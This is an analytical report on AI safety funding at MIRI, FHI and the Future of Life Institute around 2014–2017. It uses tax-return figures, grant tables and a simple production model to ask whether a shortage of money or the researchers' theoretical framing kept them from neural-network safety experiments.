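# AI safety funding before and after 2016, and whether money had held back work on neural networks

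## What would it mean for money to have been the constraint?

AI safety here means research that is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe or existential harm, and that the people doing it describe that way. Existential harm is human extinction or something about as bad. Organised work on the problem began around 2000 and consisted of mathematics and philosophy for most of its first fifteen years. Researchers wrote about idealised rational agents, which are imagined systems that hold beliefs, have a goal, and always take the action they expect to serve that goal best. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) links this approach to decision theory and to a wider habit in AI research of modelling systems as maximisers of expected value.

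Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, spread rapidly through AI research from 2012 onward. Safety researchers came to them late. Burden calls the field's work before 2014 largely theoretical and says experiments became more common after that. Much more money arrived in the same years, so one possible explanation, the budget explanation, is that the early researchers would have run experiments sooner if somebody had paid for them. The rival framing explanation is that they expected to learn little from neural networks because of what they took the problem to be and which methods they thought could help with it. If so, they would have gone on doing theory even with ten times the money.

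Four organisations matter most to the story.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its research in the period at issue was mostly mathematical.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's future, AI among them.
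- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit dating from 2014, with Max Tegmark among its founders. It awarded grants for AI safety research in 2015.
- Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

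Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its own AI safety work from 2015, while *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2016 as the year the organization made the subject a focus area. The discrepancy matters here because the argument from timing depends on gaps of a year or two.

### Why researchers might have stayed with theory

What MIRI's staff wrote at the time gives the framing explanation good support. In the post *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) described choosing problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. The post gives the example of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody could write that program, because it would need a model of the world in which it could locate carbon atoms, and the known brute-force methods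 produce models that nobody can look inside. Image recognition, by contrast, could be solved with enough computing power, because a program could test every possible hypothesis about which answers score well and keep the ones that fit.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, makes tasks like image recognition practical. A footnote in the post describes such problems as important for building capable systems but a lower priority for making those systems serve human interests. MIRI's staff also avoided topics that ordinary AI research would probably deal with anyway, and by 2015 neural networks were hardly neglected. People who reasoned this way had reason not to work on neural networks, whatever their budget.

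The post calls extensive testing essential but insufficient, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that where mistakes can cost lives "it is crucial that certain theoretical insights come first". This is a claim about order, so someone who holds it could still run experiments later. These statements should also be read with some caution, because researchers who can only afford pen and paper may come to believe that pen-and-paper problems are the important ones. One of MIRI's filters required that a problem allow productive mathematical work today, which is sensible for any small institute but also convenient if it has little money.

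Money could have been the constraint because there was so little of it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the combined 2014 spending of MIRI and FHI, which did almost all AI safety work at the time, at $1.75 million. The same post gave a very rough estimate of $300,000 a year for a safety researcher at an AI company, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the two institutes' combined budget would have paid for fewer than six people. The cost of computing alone is a weaker explanation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago, a language model could be trained on a handful of graphics processors, which an academic could afford. If money was a constraint, the shortage was probably in funding for salaries.

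### What counts as an experiment

A neural-network safety experiment is a study that trains or tests a neural network in order to learn about a safety problem.

For a clear case, suppose a team trains a network to play a racing game and rewards it for points, although the team wants it to finish the race. The researchers then count how often the trained network drives in circles collecting points, and test changes to the reward that might stop it. The safety problem is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

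Soares and Fallenstein's agenda is clearly not experimental work on neural networks. One of its problems, naturalized induction, is how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself, and which starting assumptions it should use. Researchers can work on that without training anything. The agenda does cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, given the task of building an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. But the algorithm was not a neural network, and Soares and Fallenstein only borrowed the result as an illustration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) does not qualify either, because it proposed experiments rather than reporting new ones. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it defined a research agenda around five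 problems, including reward hacking.

The borderline case is adversarial defence, which makes a classifier harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) includes such work in AI safety and treats it as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. When classifying conference papers in *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) separated robustness research on narrow or deployed models from safety research on highly capable ones. Nearly all adversarial defence would count under a broader rule, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine this rule in *What Is AI Safety?* and find it in tension with how people in the field talk.

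This report counts a study of adversarial defence as safety work if its authors say they did it to help prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The definition is deliberately narrow, because a broader one would include work that ordinary computer science budgets paid for, and the supposed gap before 2015 would shrink or disappear simply because more work was counted. But relying on stated purpose leaves the count open to relabelling, where researchers describe work they would have done anyway as safety work to win a grant.

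### The smallest input sets the output

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output while the others stay fixed. More of any other input changes nothing. For safety experiments the simplest model has three inputs:

experiments per year = the smallest of M, P and W

The number of experiments run is min(M, P, W), where M is the number the money would cover, P is the number qualified people have time to run, and W is the number researchers are willing to run, given their view of the problem. Economists call this form a Leontief production function.

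A hypothetical institute has $600,000 a year for experiments, and each experiment costs $100,000, so M is 6. Four of its staff can train neural networks, and each can finish one experiment a year, so P is 4. The staff think only one question a year is worth answering by experiment, so W is 1.

| Hypothetical situation | M (money) | P (people) | W (willingness) | Experiments run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
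| Starting point | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Budget doubles, nothing else changes | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Original budget, but staff now see ten questions worth testing | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Institute also finds four more qualified people | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Budget then doubles | 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Doubling the budget at the starting point buys no experiments, so the extra $600,000 is spent on theory or saved. Doubling it in the last row buys two more experiments before the institute runs out of people. Whether money was the constraint therefore depends on the time and place. It could have been the constraint for a university group in 2016 but not for MIRI in 2012.

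The inputs are less independent in practice than in the model. Money can raise P, because a funder can pay for doctoral students, though that takes years. Framing can lower P, because an institute hires for the work it believes in. MIRI, for example, wrote in a 2015 post that it chose researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science. And a funder who cannot change anybody's mind can still raise W across the whole field by paying different people. In that case more money produces more experiments, even though no amount of money would have changed what the original institutes did. The budget explanation, as used here, is the stronger claim that the early researchers themselves would have run experiments if they had had the money.

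### An award is not spending

A funder promises an award on the grant date but often pays it out over three to five years. Measuring funding by awards instead of spending can therefore shift the apparent timing of a cause by a year or more.

AI Impacts assumed that recipients of FLI's 2015 grants spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later, partly because money takes months to get through a university's administration. The percentages come from aggregate data, and AI Impacts warns that they will be wrong for individual grants. They still suggest that a grant awarded in late 2015 can hardly have paid for much of an experiment published in early 2016.

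Multi-year grants also distort yearly totals. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the example of a five-year, $11 million award that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. A chart of awards puts all $11 million in 2021. Spread over five years, the award comes to $2.2 million a year, which is closer to what the centre could use annually. Even an annualised figure may be too high for a new centre's early years, because it has to hire staff before it can spend the money on salaries. AI Impacts noted that if the centres starting up in 2017 hired slowly, this would restrain overall spending, although its rough forecast for the year was still a rise.

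### What each explanation predicts

If budgets held the work back, experiments should follow a rise in spending after roughly the time it takes to hire someone, run a study and write it up, which is probably one to two years. Few should appear earlier. The framing explanation ties experiments to a change of mind, or to the arrival of people who never shared the old view, so some cheap experiments could appear before any grant had paid out, and large sums could be spent without producing any. A delay of the right length is weak evidence by itself, because other things changed too. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Burden credits the attention from the book and from deep learning with attracting both researchers and funding. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* adds that agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI specialised in, emerged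 before deep learning took over. In 2005, even a well-funded researcher with an open mind might have found few networks worth studying.

The most informative comparison is what an existing institute does with a larger budget, because the people and their ideas stay roughly the same while the money changes. An institute that had wanted to run experiments all along would probably buy computing time and hire people who can train networks, while one that believed in theory would probably hire more theorists. The prediction is less clear if the institute's views change at the same time, as MIRI's did to some extent. MIRI (2017) lists a talk by Jessica Taylor on an agenda about the risks of highly capable machine-learning systems. However, writing an agenda costs little, so MIRI could have afforded one years earlier.

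Large unspent reserves count against the budget explanation, since an institute that badly wants to run a project and has the cash would normally run it. If the budget explanation is right, we would expect low reserves and good proposals going unfunded. The framing explanation is compatible with both large and low reserves, because an institute can spend all its money on theory. Low reserves are therefore much weaker evidence than large ones. But large reserves can have other causes too. A prudent charity keeps some months of expenses in hand, a multi-year award can sit in the accounts until its later years, and money can go unspent because nobody suitable has applied for the job, in which case people were the constraint.

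If the budget explanation is right, the early theorists should appear as authors on the experimental papers once they can pay for experiments. If the framing explanation is right, most authors should be newcomers from machine learning, working in universities and companies, who brought their methods with them. People who changed employer are harder to classify. AI Impacts reports that several key researchers moved from MIRI, FHI, FLI and academic groups to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If they began running experiments there, the cause could be the companies' money and computers, or they could have changed their minds earlier and moved for that reason. Grant applications and papers from before the move would help to distinguish these cases. Earlier records would also help in judging a newcomer whose "safety" project looks much like his previous one.

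## What did MIRI and FHI spend, and did more money change their research?

MIRI's spending rose more than sixfold between 2014 and 2019, and FHI grew from a director and three salaried researchers to about 40 staff just before the 2020 pandemic. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI throughout and Nick Bostrom directed FHI, so how the two institutes used the extra money gives some idea of what they would have done with it earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Nate Soares replaced Luke Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director in 2015, and MIRI's senior staff changed their minds about several things while the money was coming in.

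### MIRI's accounts from 2010 to 2019

American charities report their finances each year on Form 990, a public tax return. The figures below come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page where the news organisation ProPublica reproduces data from MIRI's returns. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 has the same totals for 2015 and 2016. The measure of reserves here is net assets, which are what a charity owns minus what it owes. The last two columns divide net assets by spending in the same year and in the following year, respectively.

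| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) | Reserves in years of that year's spending | Reserves in years of next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
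| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

At the end of 2013, MIRI held $1,778,189, enough for 2.5 years at that year's spending of $702,093. Dividing by past spending overstates how long a growing institute's reserves will last, because its spending is rising. The difference is proportionally largest at the end of 2014, when MIRI had 2.3 years of reserves based on that year's spending but 1.3 based on the next year's.

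In some years MIRI's net assets grew by more than its surplus. In 2017 its surplus was $3.8 million, but its net assets rose by $4.5 million. Gains on investments it had not yet sold probably account for most of the difference, because Form 990 doesn't count them as revenue.

### How much of the reserves MIRI could have spent

Until 2012 MIRI had little money in reserve. Its reserves at the end of 2011 would have covered about four months of spending in 2012, so the accounts for those years are consistent with a shortage of money. That changed in 2013, when MIRI raised $1.72 million and spent only $0.70 million. Neural networks were already spreading through AI research by then, so the reserves in 2013 and 2014 matter most for judging whether a lack of money held back work on them.

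Some of the money was ordinary prudence. According to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), MIRI had based its earlier fundraising targets on keeping one year of expenses in hand, and it moved to a year and a half in 2017 because it had become larger. Those rules give a rough figure for what it could have spent:

spare reserves = net assets − (years of expenses to keep × next year's spending)

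MIRI's spare money was $0.83 million at the end of 2013 ($1.78 million minus $0.95 million), $0.53 million at the end of 2014 and, with the longer rule, $2.16 million at the end of 2017. At AI Impacts' rate of $300,000 a year for a company researcher, the 2013 sum would have paid for nearly three researcher-years, the 2014 sum for fewer than two and the 2017 sum for about seven. MIRI's own salaries were much lower, so the real numbers were probably somewhat higher. In 2013 MIRI could have afforded a small experimental project with one or two people for a year or two, but not a permanent team.

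Net assets include gifts that donors restricted to a particular purpose, and the totals on the tax returns do not separate them. But restrictions probably explain little of the reserves. MIRI reported that only $167,000 of its roughly $1.6 million revenue for 2015 came from grants, which are more likely than small donations to come with conditions. Most of the largest contributors on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page are individuals, including the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and several cryptocurrency investors. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended the largest grant of the period, $3.75 million over three years, for general support, so MIRI could spend it on whatever research it thought best.

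The timing of donations at least partly explains MIRI's very large reserves at the end of 2017. By about 1 December, MIRI had raised $3.16 million that year, including a single donation of $1.01 million and the first $1.25 million of the Open Philanthropy grant. Its tax return shows contributions of $5.85 million for the whole year. If both figures count gifts in the same way, about $2.7 million arrived in the last few weeks, too late to spend on research that year. Without it, reserves would have been 2.3 years of spending instead of 3.6.

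At the end of 2016, MIRI told donors that it was still fairly funding-constrained, even though it held $3.1 million. It wanted to hire while keeping a year of expenses in the bank, and it had just missed its initial fundraising target. But it had also said during the same fundraiser that gifts beyond $1.25 million would hardly affect its plans for 2017. By its own estimate, then, the shortage was limited, and the extra money would have gone into more researchers for its existing agendas.

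The next year's results suggest that the shortage of money was less severe than MIRI had feared. That year, at least, staffing limited MIRI's growth more than money did. Revenue rose two and a half times, while spending rose by a fifth. MIRI had planned in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million, but by December it expected to spend only about $1.9 million. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* attributes the shortfall to researchers leaving, so that the team grew less than budgeted. Final spending, according to the tax return, was $2.12 million, near the bottom of the planned range.

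### What the money bought before 2015

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to build communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning, and it spent most of its money on things other than technical research. It made mathematical research its main activity only in 2013. The change shows in its accounts, where income from programmes, as opposed to donations, fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, and total spending nearly halved. MIRI spent more in 2012 than in 2014, even though research was its priority only in the later year. This fits poorly with the budget explanation, although the community-building may well have attracted donors who later paid for research.

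The research that followed was cheap. MIRI paid its executives and other staff about $301,000 in total in 2013 and about $438,000 in 2014. In 2014 Muehlhauser earned $67,000 as executive director, and Yudkowsky earned $103,120. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) counts timeless decision theory among MIRI's conceptual contributions. This theory describes how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choice. He also lists early statements of corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it, and the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in mathematical logic that arises when a system tries to trust the proofs of a successor as capable as itself. A few people could work on any of these without training a neural network.

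FHI was part of Oxford University, so it filed no tax return of its own. The fullest account of its money is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Sandberg (2024), a former researcher there. It gives the following sums.

| Funder | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Oxford school that bears his name | £1.3m | 2006–2012 |
| The same school, for a programme on future technology | £1.2m | 2012–2014 |
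| A private donor, in support of that programme | £225,000 | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2m | after 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 |

Martin's founding support comes to less than £200,000 a year. The British sums from before Open Philanthropy's grants total £4.2 million to £4.4 million, depending on whether the £760,000 already includes the £225,000 gift. From 2005 to 2016, they average roughly £350,000 to £400,000 a year. The true budget was higher, because Sandberg also mentions a European Union project on human enhancement without giving its value. Subtracting the $0.95 million on MIRI's tax return from AI Impacts' 2014 total for the two institutes leaves about $0.8 million for FHI,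 although AI Impacts may have used a slightly different figure for MIRI.

FHI spent its early money mostly on philosophy. Its first large project, the European project, ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics of improving human abilities with technology. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks and published a book on the subject, along with a plan for whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. AI became a central topic only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI kept growing. That chapter eventually became *Superintelligence*. FHI could also afford some technical work, and it hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

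Sandberg says that money was short in FHI's first years and that this influenced what people worked on. Without enough unrestricted donations, researchers applied for academic grants and then had to do the less relevant work those grants required. This is good evidence that FHI's budget limited its research, but the researchers describe being kept from big questions about humanity's future rather than from training neural networks. More money in 2008 would have bought more of what FHI already wanted to do, which was then largely philosophy.

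### What MIRI did as its budget grew

MIRI's spending rose by 74% in 2015, and the institute doubled its research team. It then slowed its growth in 2016 to help the new researchers settle in and to write up a backlog of results. According to its 2016 tax return, MIRI spent $1.15 million of its $1.76 million budget on research, and its biggest result that year was Scott Garrabrant's theory of logical inductors, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. New researchers made some of the year's most notable contributions. In this first round of growth, then, MIRI used the extra money to do more theoretical research.

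In 2016, however, MIRI also started work that looks closer to research on neural networks. It announced an agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, led by Jessica Taylor, and said that half of its team would spend most of their time on it. A reply to a reader of *MIRI update and fundraising case* explains that the agenda was for a pessimistic scenario, in which advanced AI arrives soon and relies on techniques not much better understood than deep learning. Outside that scenario, MIRI still hoped that AI developers would build on more principled methods.

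The new agenda dealt mainly with error tolerance (limiting the harm from a system that is not perfectly reliable) and value specification (giving a system a better approximation of what people want). MIRI held three workshops on the agenda in 2016. In its strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) expected modest progress on both topics from Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Ryan Carey and FHI's Armstrong. Other researchers stayed with the older topics.

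Soares predicted and later scored the progress in each area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI published his scores in 2017. Vingean reflection, in the third row, concerns how an agent can reason about systems more intelligent than itself.

| Area | 2015 progress | 2016 forecast | 2016 progress | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
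| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom two areas, which cover most of the machine-learning agenda, fell short of the forecast, while the mathematical areas met or beat it. These are one person's judgements of his own institute's work, but they probably influenced what the staff worked on. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the institute reduced its focus on the machine-learning agenda in 2017, having found it "less obviously tractable than our other research agendas thus far".

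A lack of money probably wasn't the reason MIRI cut back the agenda, since its revenue more than doubled that year. Staff turnover may have contributed, because an agenda that depends on a handful of people can fail when one or two of them leave. But MIRI had several million dollars in the bank and could have tried to replace anyone who left if it had thought the work promising enough.

MIRI put the new money into programmers instead. Early in 2017 its senior staff had concluded that human-level AI was likely to come sooner than they had thought, and was more likely to resemble current machine learning. MIRI began a new line of exploratory research and advertised for software engineers to build and test what it then called "AI safety ideas related to machine learning". By December it had hired its first two: Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had worked on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick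 Tarleton, formerly the lead architect of a search company. It had previously meant to grow slowly and stop at 13 to 17 researchers, but now planned to add about ten research staff over two years, mostly engineers.

MIRI's expansion into new research directions fits the budget explanation better than any other episode in its history, because MIRI had wanted to do more than it could afford and did so once it had the money. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* says that MIRI had talked in 2015 about exploring several research programmes at once when it could support a larger team. Soares wrote in 2018 that financial success had made it possible to pursue new directions in addition to the old ones. At least one of the new directions drew heavily on approaches he had been considering in 2015.

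However, the programming was mostly aimed at systems other than neural networks. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps, each of which makes its errors a little smaller. According to Soares, MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, with foundations that people could understand from the start. He said that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks and that the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI's programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language that mathematicians and logicians tend to like. Another of the directions involved experiments on specific alignment problems in computational environments, so the programme was not pure theory.

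Benya Fallenstein had started the forerunner of this research at MIRI around 2015, without knowing whether it would lead anywhere. The idea therefore came before most of the money, and one researcher's salary was enough to try it. A comparable trial with neural networks would have taken about as much staff time.

From 2018, MIRI kept most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish. It feared that some insights could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and its researchers said they thought more freely in private. Secrecy makes it harder for donors to judge MIRI's work, but Soares said the policy had become workable partly because funding was less of a bottleneck than before, though still somewhat of one. Some experiments on neural networks may therefore have gone unreported, but given his description of the research programme, there were probably not many.

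### FHI's larger budget went mostly to other subjects

FHI's income grew after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. It used a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute to found its Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which opened in 2016 to study policy. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI to set up a programme on AI governance, which eventually became FHI's largest team. FHI also set up groups on biological risks and the ethics of population size, and a two-year programme in which young researchers could develop their own interests. In 2018 it began funding doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

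Sandberg writes that Open Philanthropy's large, unrestricted grants left FHI free to expand wherever it thought it could make the most difference. It mostly chose policy, ethics and other risks. If FHI had been waiting ten years for the money to train neural networks, it would presumably have started with that.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a small technical group, whose work moved closer to mainstream machine learning. In 2017 FHI listed among its key outputs a paper by David Abel, John Salvatier, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They proposed a general way for a person to guide such a system while it learns, whatever its internal design. FHI presented this as a contribution to safe exploration, the problem of learning without doing anything disastrous, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*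 had included in its agenda the year before. A general framework like this can apply to neural networks, but devising it doesn't require training one, so the paper is at most a borderline case of a neural-network safety experiment.

Sandberg says FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly out of interest and partly to answer AI practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. These reasons for the shift have little to do with budgets. The money presumably helped with salaries and travel, but the researchers were responding to an audience that had only recently begun to pay attention, and a larger grant in 2010 would not have created that audience.

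### Comparative advantage, pay and the difficulty of hiring

Both institutes had several times more money by 2018 than in 2014, and neither put much of the increase into experiments on neural networks. This counts against the claim that their budgets alone had kept them from such work. But the evidence covers only two organisations, and much of it comes from what they told donors. An institute might also have wanted to run experiments earlier but, for other reasons, still not run them once it had the money.

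One possible explanation is comparative advantage. By 2016, researchers who wanted to train large networks could do so at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with better computers and better pay. MIRI might reasonably have left experiments to them and continued with the mathematics that few others would do. It did pay attention to what others were doing. After *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, MIRI cut back its general outreach to AI researchers to work more closely with people it knew at the companies, including on a joint research project with DeepMind. If comparative advantage is the whole explanation, we can learn little from MIRI's choices in 2016 about what it would have done with more money in 2010, when nobody else was running the experiments.

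It does not seem to be the whole explanation. Soares argued that even major progress in making current systems more robust would leave an advanced system built on similar principles too opaque to align. Someone who believes that has a reason to avoid the work whether or not anybody else is doing it. When MIRI had $0.83 million to spare at the end of 2013, almost nobody was running safety experiments on neural networks. MIRI's expectation that ordinary AI research would deal with such problems was a prediction about the problem and about other researchers, so it is part of the framing explanation.

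Another possibility is that MIRI could not pay enough. In 2014 its salaries for everyone except the executives totaled $253,532, less than AI Impacts' estimate for a single safety researcher at a company, even if that estimate includes overheads. MIRI would have struggled to compete for people who could train neural networks, and its modest reserves in 2013 and 2014 would not have helped for long. This is the best reason to think that money may have mattered before 2015.

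By the end of 2017 pay was much less of an obstacle. MIRI was telling applicants that it was generally happy to pay excellent researchers and engineers whatever salary they needed. It said it particularly wanted engineers with machine-learning experience, but the best-paid person it hired was Edward Kmett, whom it introduced as a prolific Haskell developer known for popularising a technique in functional programming. According to ProPublica, he earned $428,513 in 2019, about 60% of what the entire institute had spent in 2013.

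Donors' expectations might also have held the institutes back. People who gave to MIRI because they liked its mathematics could have stopped giving if it had turned to neural networks, so a bigger budget would not necessarily have given it more freedom. This is plausible for small donors, but it is a poor explanation of what MIRI did with Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made its first grant, of $500,000, in 2016, so it is unlikely to have objected to a change of method.

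Hiring was difficult for both institutes, but for different reasons. Soares explained that MIRI had previously known how to use only a fairly unusual kind of mathematician and had insisted on people whose taste in research was very close to its own. The new directions could use good engineers from many backgrounds, and MIRI (2018) found hiring for them much easier. Even so, by late November 2018 it had gained only two of the ten research staff it wanted by the end of 2019. Much of MIRI's shortage of suitable people followed from the kind of work it had chosen. People who could train neural networks were also scarce and expensive, but MIRI had hardly looked for them before 2017.

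At FHI, the university was the obstacle to spending. The £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and Sandberg says a large part of it remained unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to handle FHI's hiring, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from recruiting or raising money. The unspent money is therefore weak evidence of what FHI's researchers wanted to do, but it does show that by 2018 the institute had more money than it could use to hire staff.

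## What did the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants pay for?

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced about $7 million for 37 teams, to be paid over up to three years. That was four times what MIRI and FHI together had spent in 2014, and about two thirds of it went to people outside those two institutes. Only three of the 37 projects, with 3.6% of the money, set out to study neural networks. One would expect a good number of the projects to be safety experiments on neural networks if a shortage of money had been holding such work back.

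### From a conference in Puerto Rico to 37 awards

The round began with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. Jaan Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people from AI research, economics, law and ethics attended, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The conference led to an open letter, which more than 8,600 people signed during the year, and to a document on research priorities, on which FLI based its grants.

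Elon Musk attended, and in mid-January he announced a gift of $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers had called safety important and that he agreed with them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) said that most of the money would go to technical research.

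The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to award about $6 million in the first round, according to the call for proposals in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and larger groups for $500,000 to $2 million to set up a centre for AI policy. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. The computer-science topics were verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not cause harm), security against manipulation, and human control. A study of neural networks could have fitted under any of the last three.

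FLI also wanted to fund work that others would not. It told applicants that a project suited to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, or to a company's research department would generally be a poor candidate. Companies were already spending heavily on deep learning by 2015, so some researchers may have taken this as a hint to propose work on something else.

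Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy's staff read first-round proposals with the help of Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who also joined FLI's review panel. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the proposals as strong overall, but with significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of its reviewers had implied. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, which was enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered the strongest.

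Open Philanthropy's money also helped FLI work around a condition on Musk's gift, which had to be paid out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. A two-year project costing $100,000 a year would leave $100,000 unspent in the third year, so FLI could hardly award the whole $6 million if it funded any short projects. The extra money let it fund them anyway. Open Philanthropy also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many of them agreed.

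Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution add up to $7.19 million. FLI's annual report puts the total awarded at $7.1 million and its programme page puts it at $6.5 million, but the individual grants listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The shares below use the last figure because only that one is broken down by project. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, mostly on first instalments to the teams, so some money reached the universities that year even if researchers did not start spending it until 2016, as AI Impacts assumed.

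### Sorting the awards by method

A project is in the neural-network group below if its title or abstract proposes work on neural networks or deep learning. The Platzer, Roff and Rossi projects are sorted by title alone.

| Method | Lead researchers | Awards | Sum | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Herd, Li, Sotala | 3 | $240,042 | 3.6% |
| Other machine learning and AI systems | Dietterich, Ermon, Liang, Parkes, Rubinstein, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weller, Ziebart | 9 | $1,584,589 | 23.6% |
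| Formal verification and logic | Aiken, Fallenstein, Ramana Kumar, Platzer | 4 | $587,563 | 8.8% |
| Value learning and machine ethics, without neural networks | Christiano, Conitzer, Evans, Ouyang, Rossi, Russell, Weld | 7 | $1,394,689 | 20.8% |
| Strategy and policy | Asaro, Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Roff, Selman, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge | 10 | $2,449,140 | 36.5% |
| Outreach and training | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach | 4 | $448,807 | 6.7% |
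| Total | | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The largest neural-network award, $121,642, went to Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, who wanted to predict when a deep network for recognising objects in images would be wrong. Li planned to estimate how far a new image was from the kind of data the network worked well on, so that a robot could hold back when the distance was large. Seth Herd of the University of Colorado received $98,400 to run a neural-network model of human motivation in a very simple environment and see whether its goals drifted as it learned. Kaj Sotala's $20,000, the smallest award of the round, paid for a literature review and some experiments on whether deep learning could pick up the concepts people use to define moral values.

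Much of the other machine-learning work dealt with systems that fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted systems to detect situations their designers had not modelled, and then to act cautiously or ask a person for help. Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago proposed making predictions that assume the worst case consistent with past observations. Manuela Veloso's project on robots that explain their decisions and David Parkes's on economic rules for groups of learning agents were less closely related to this problem.

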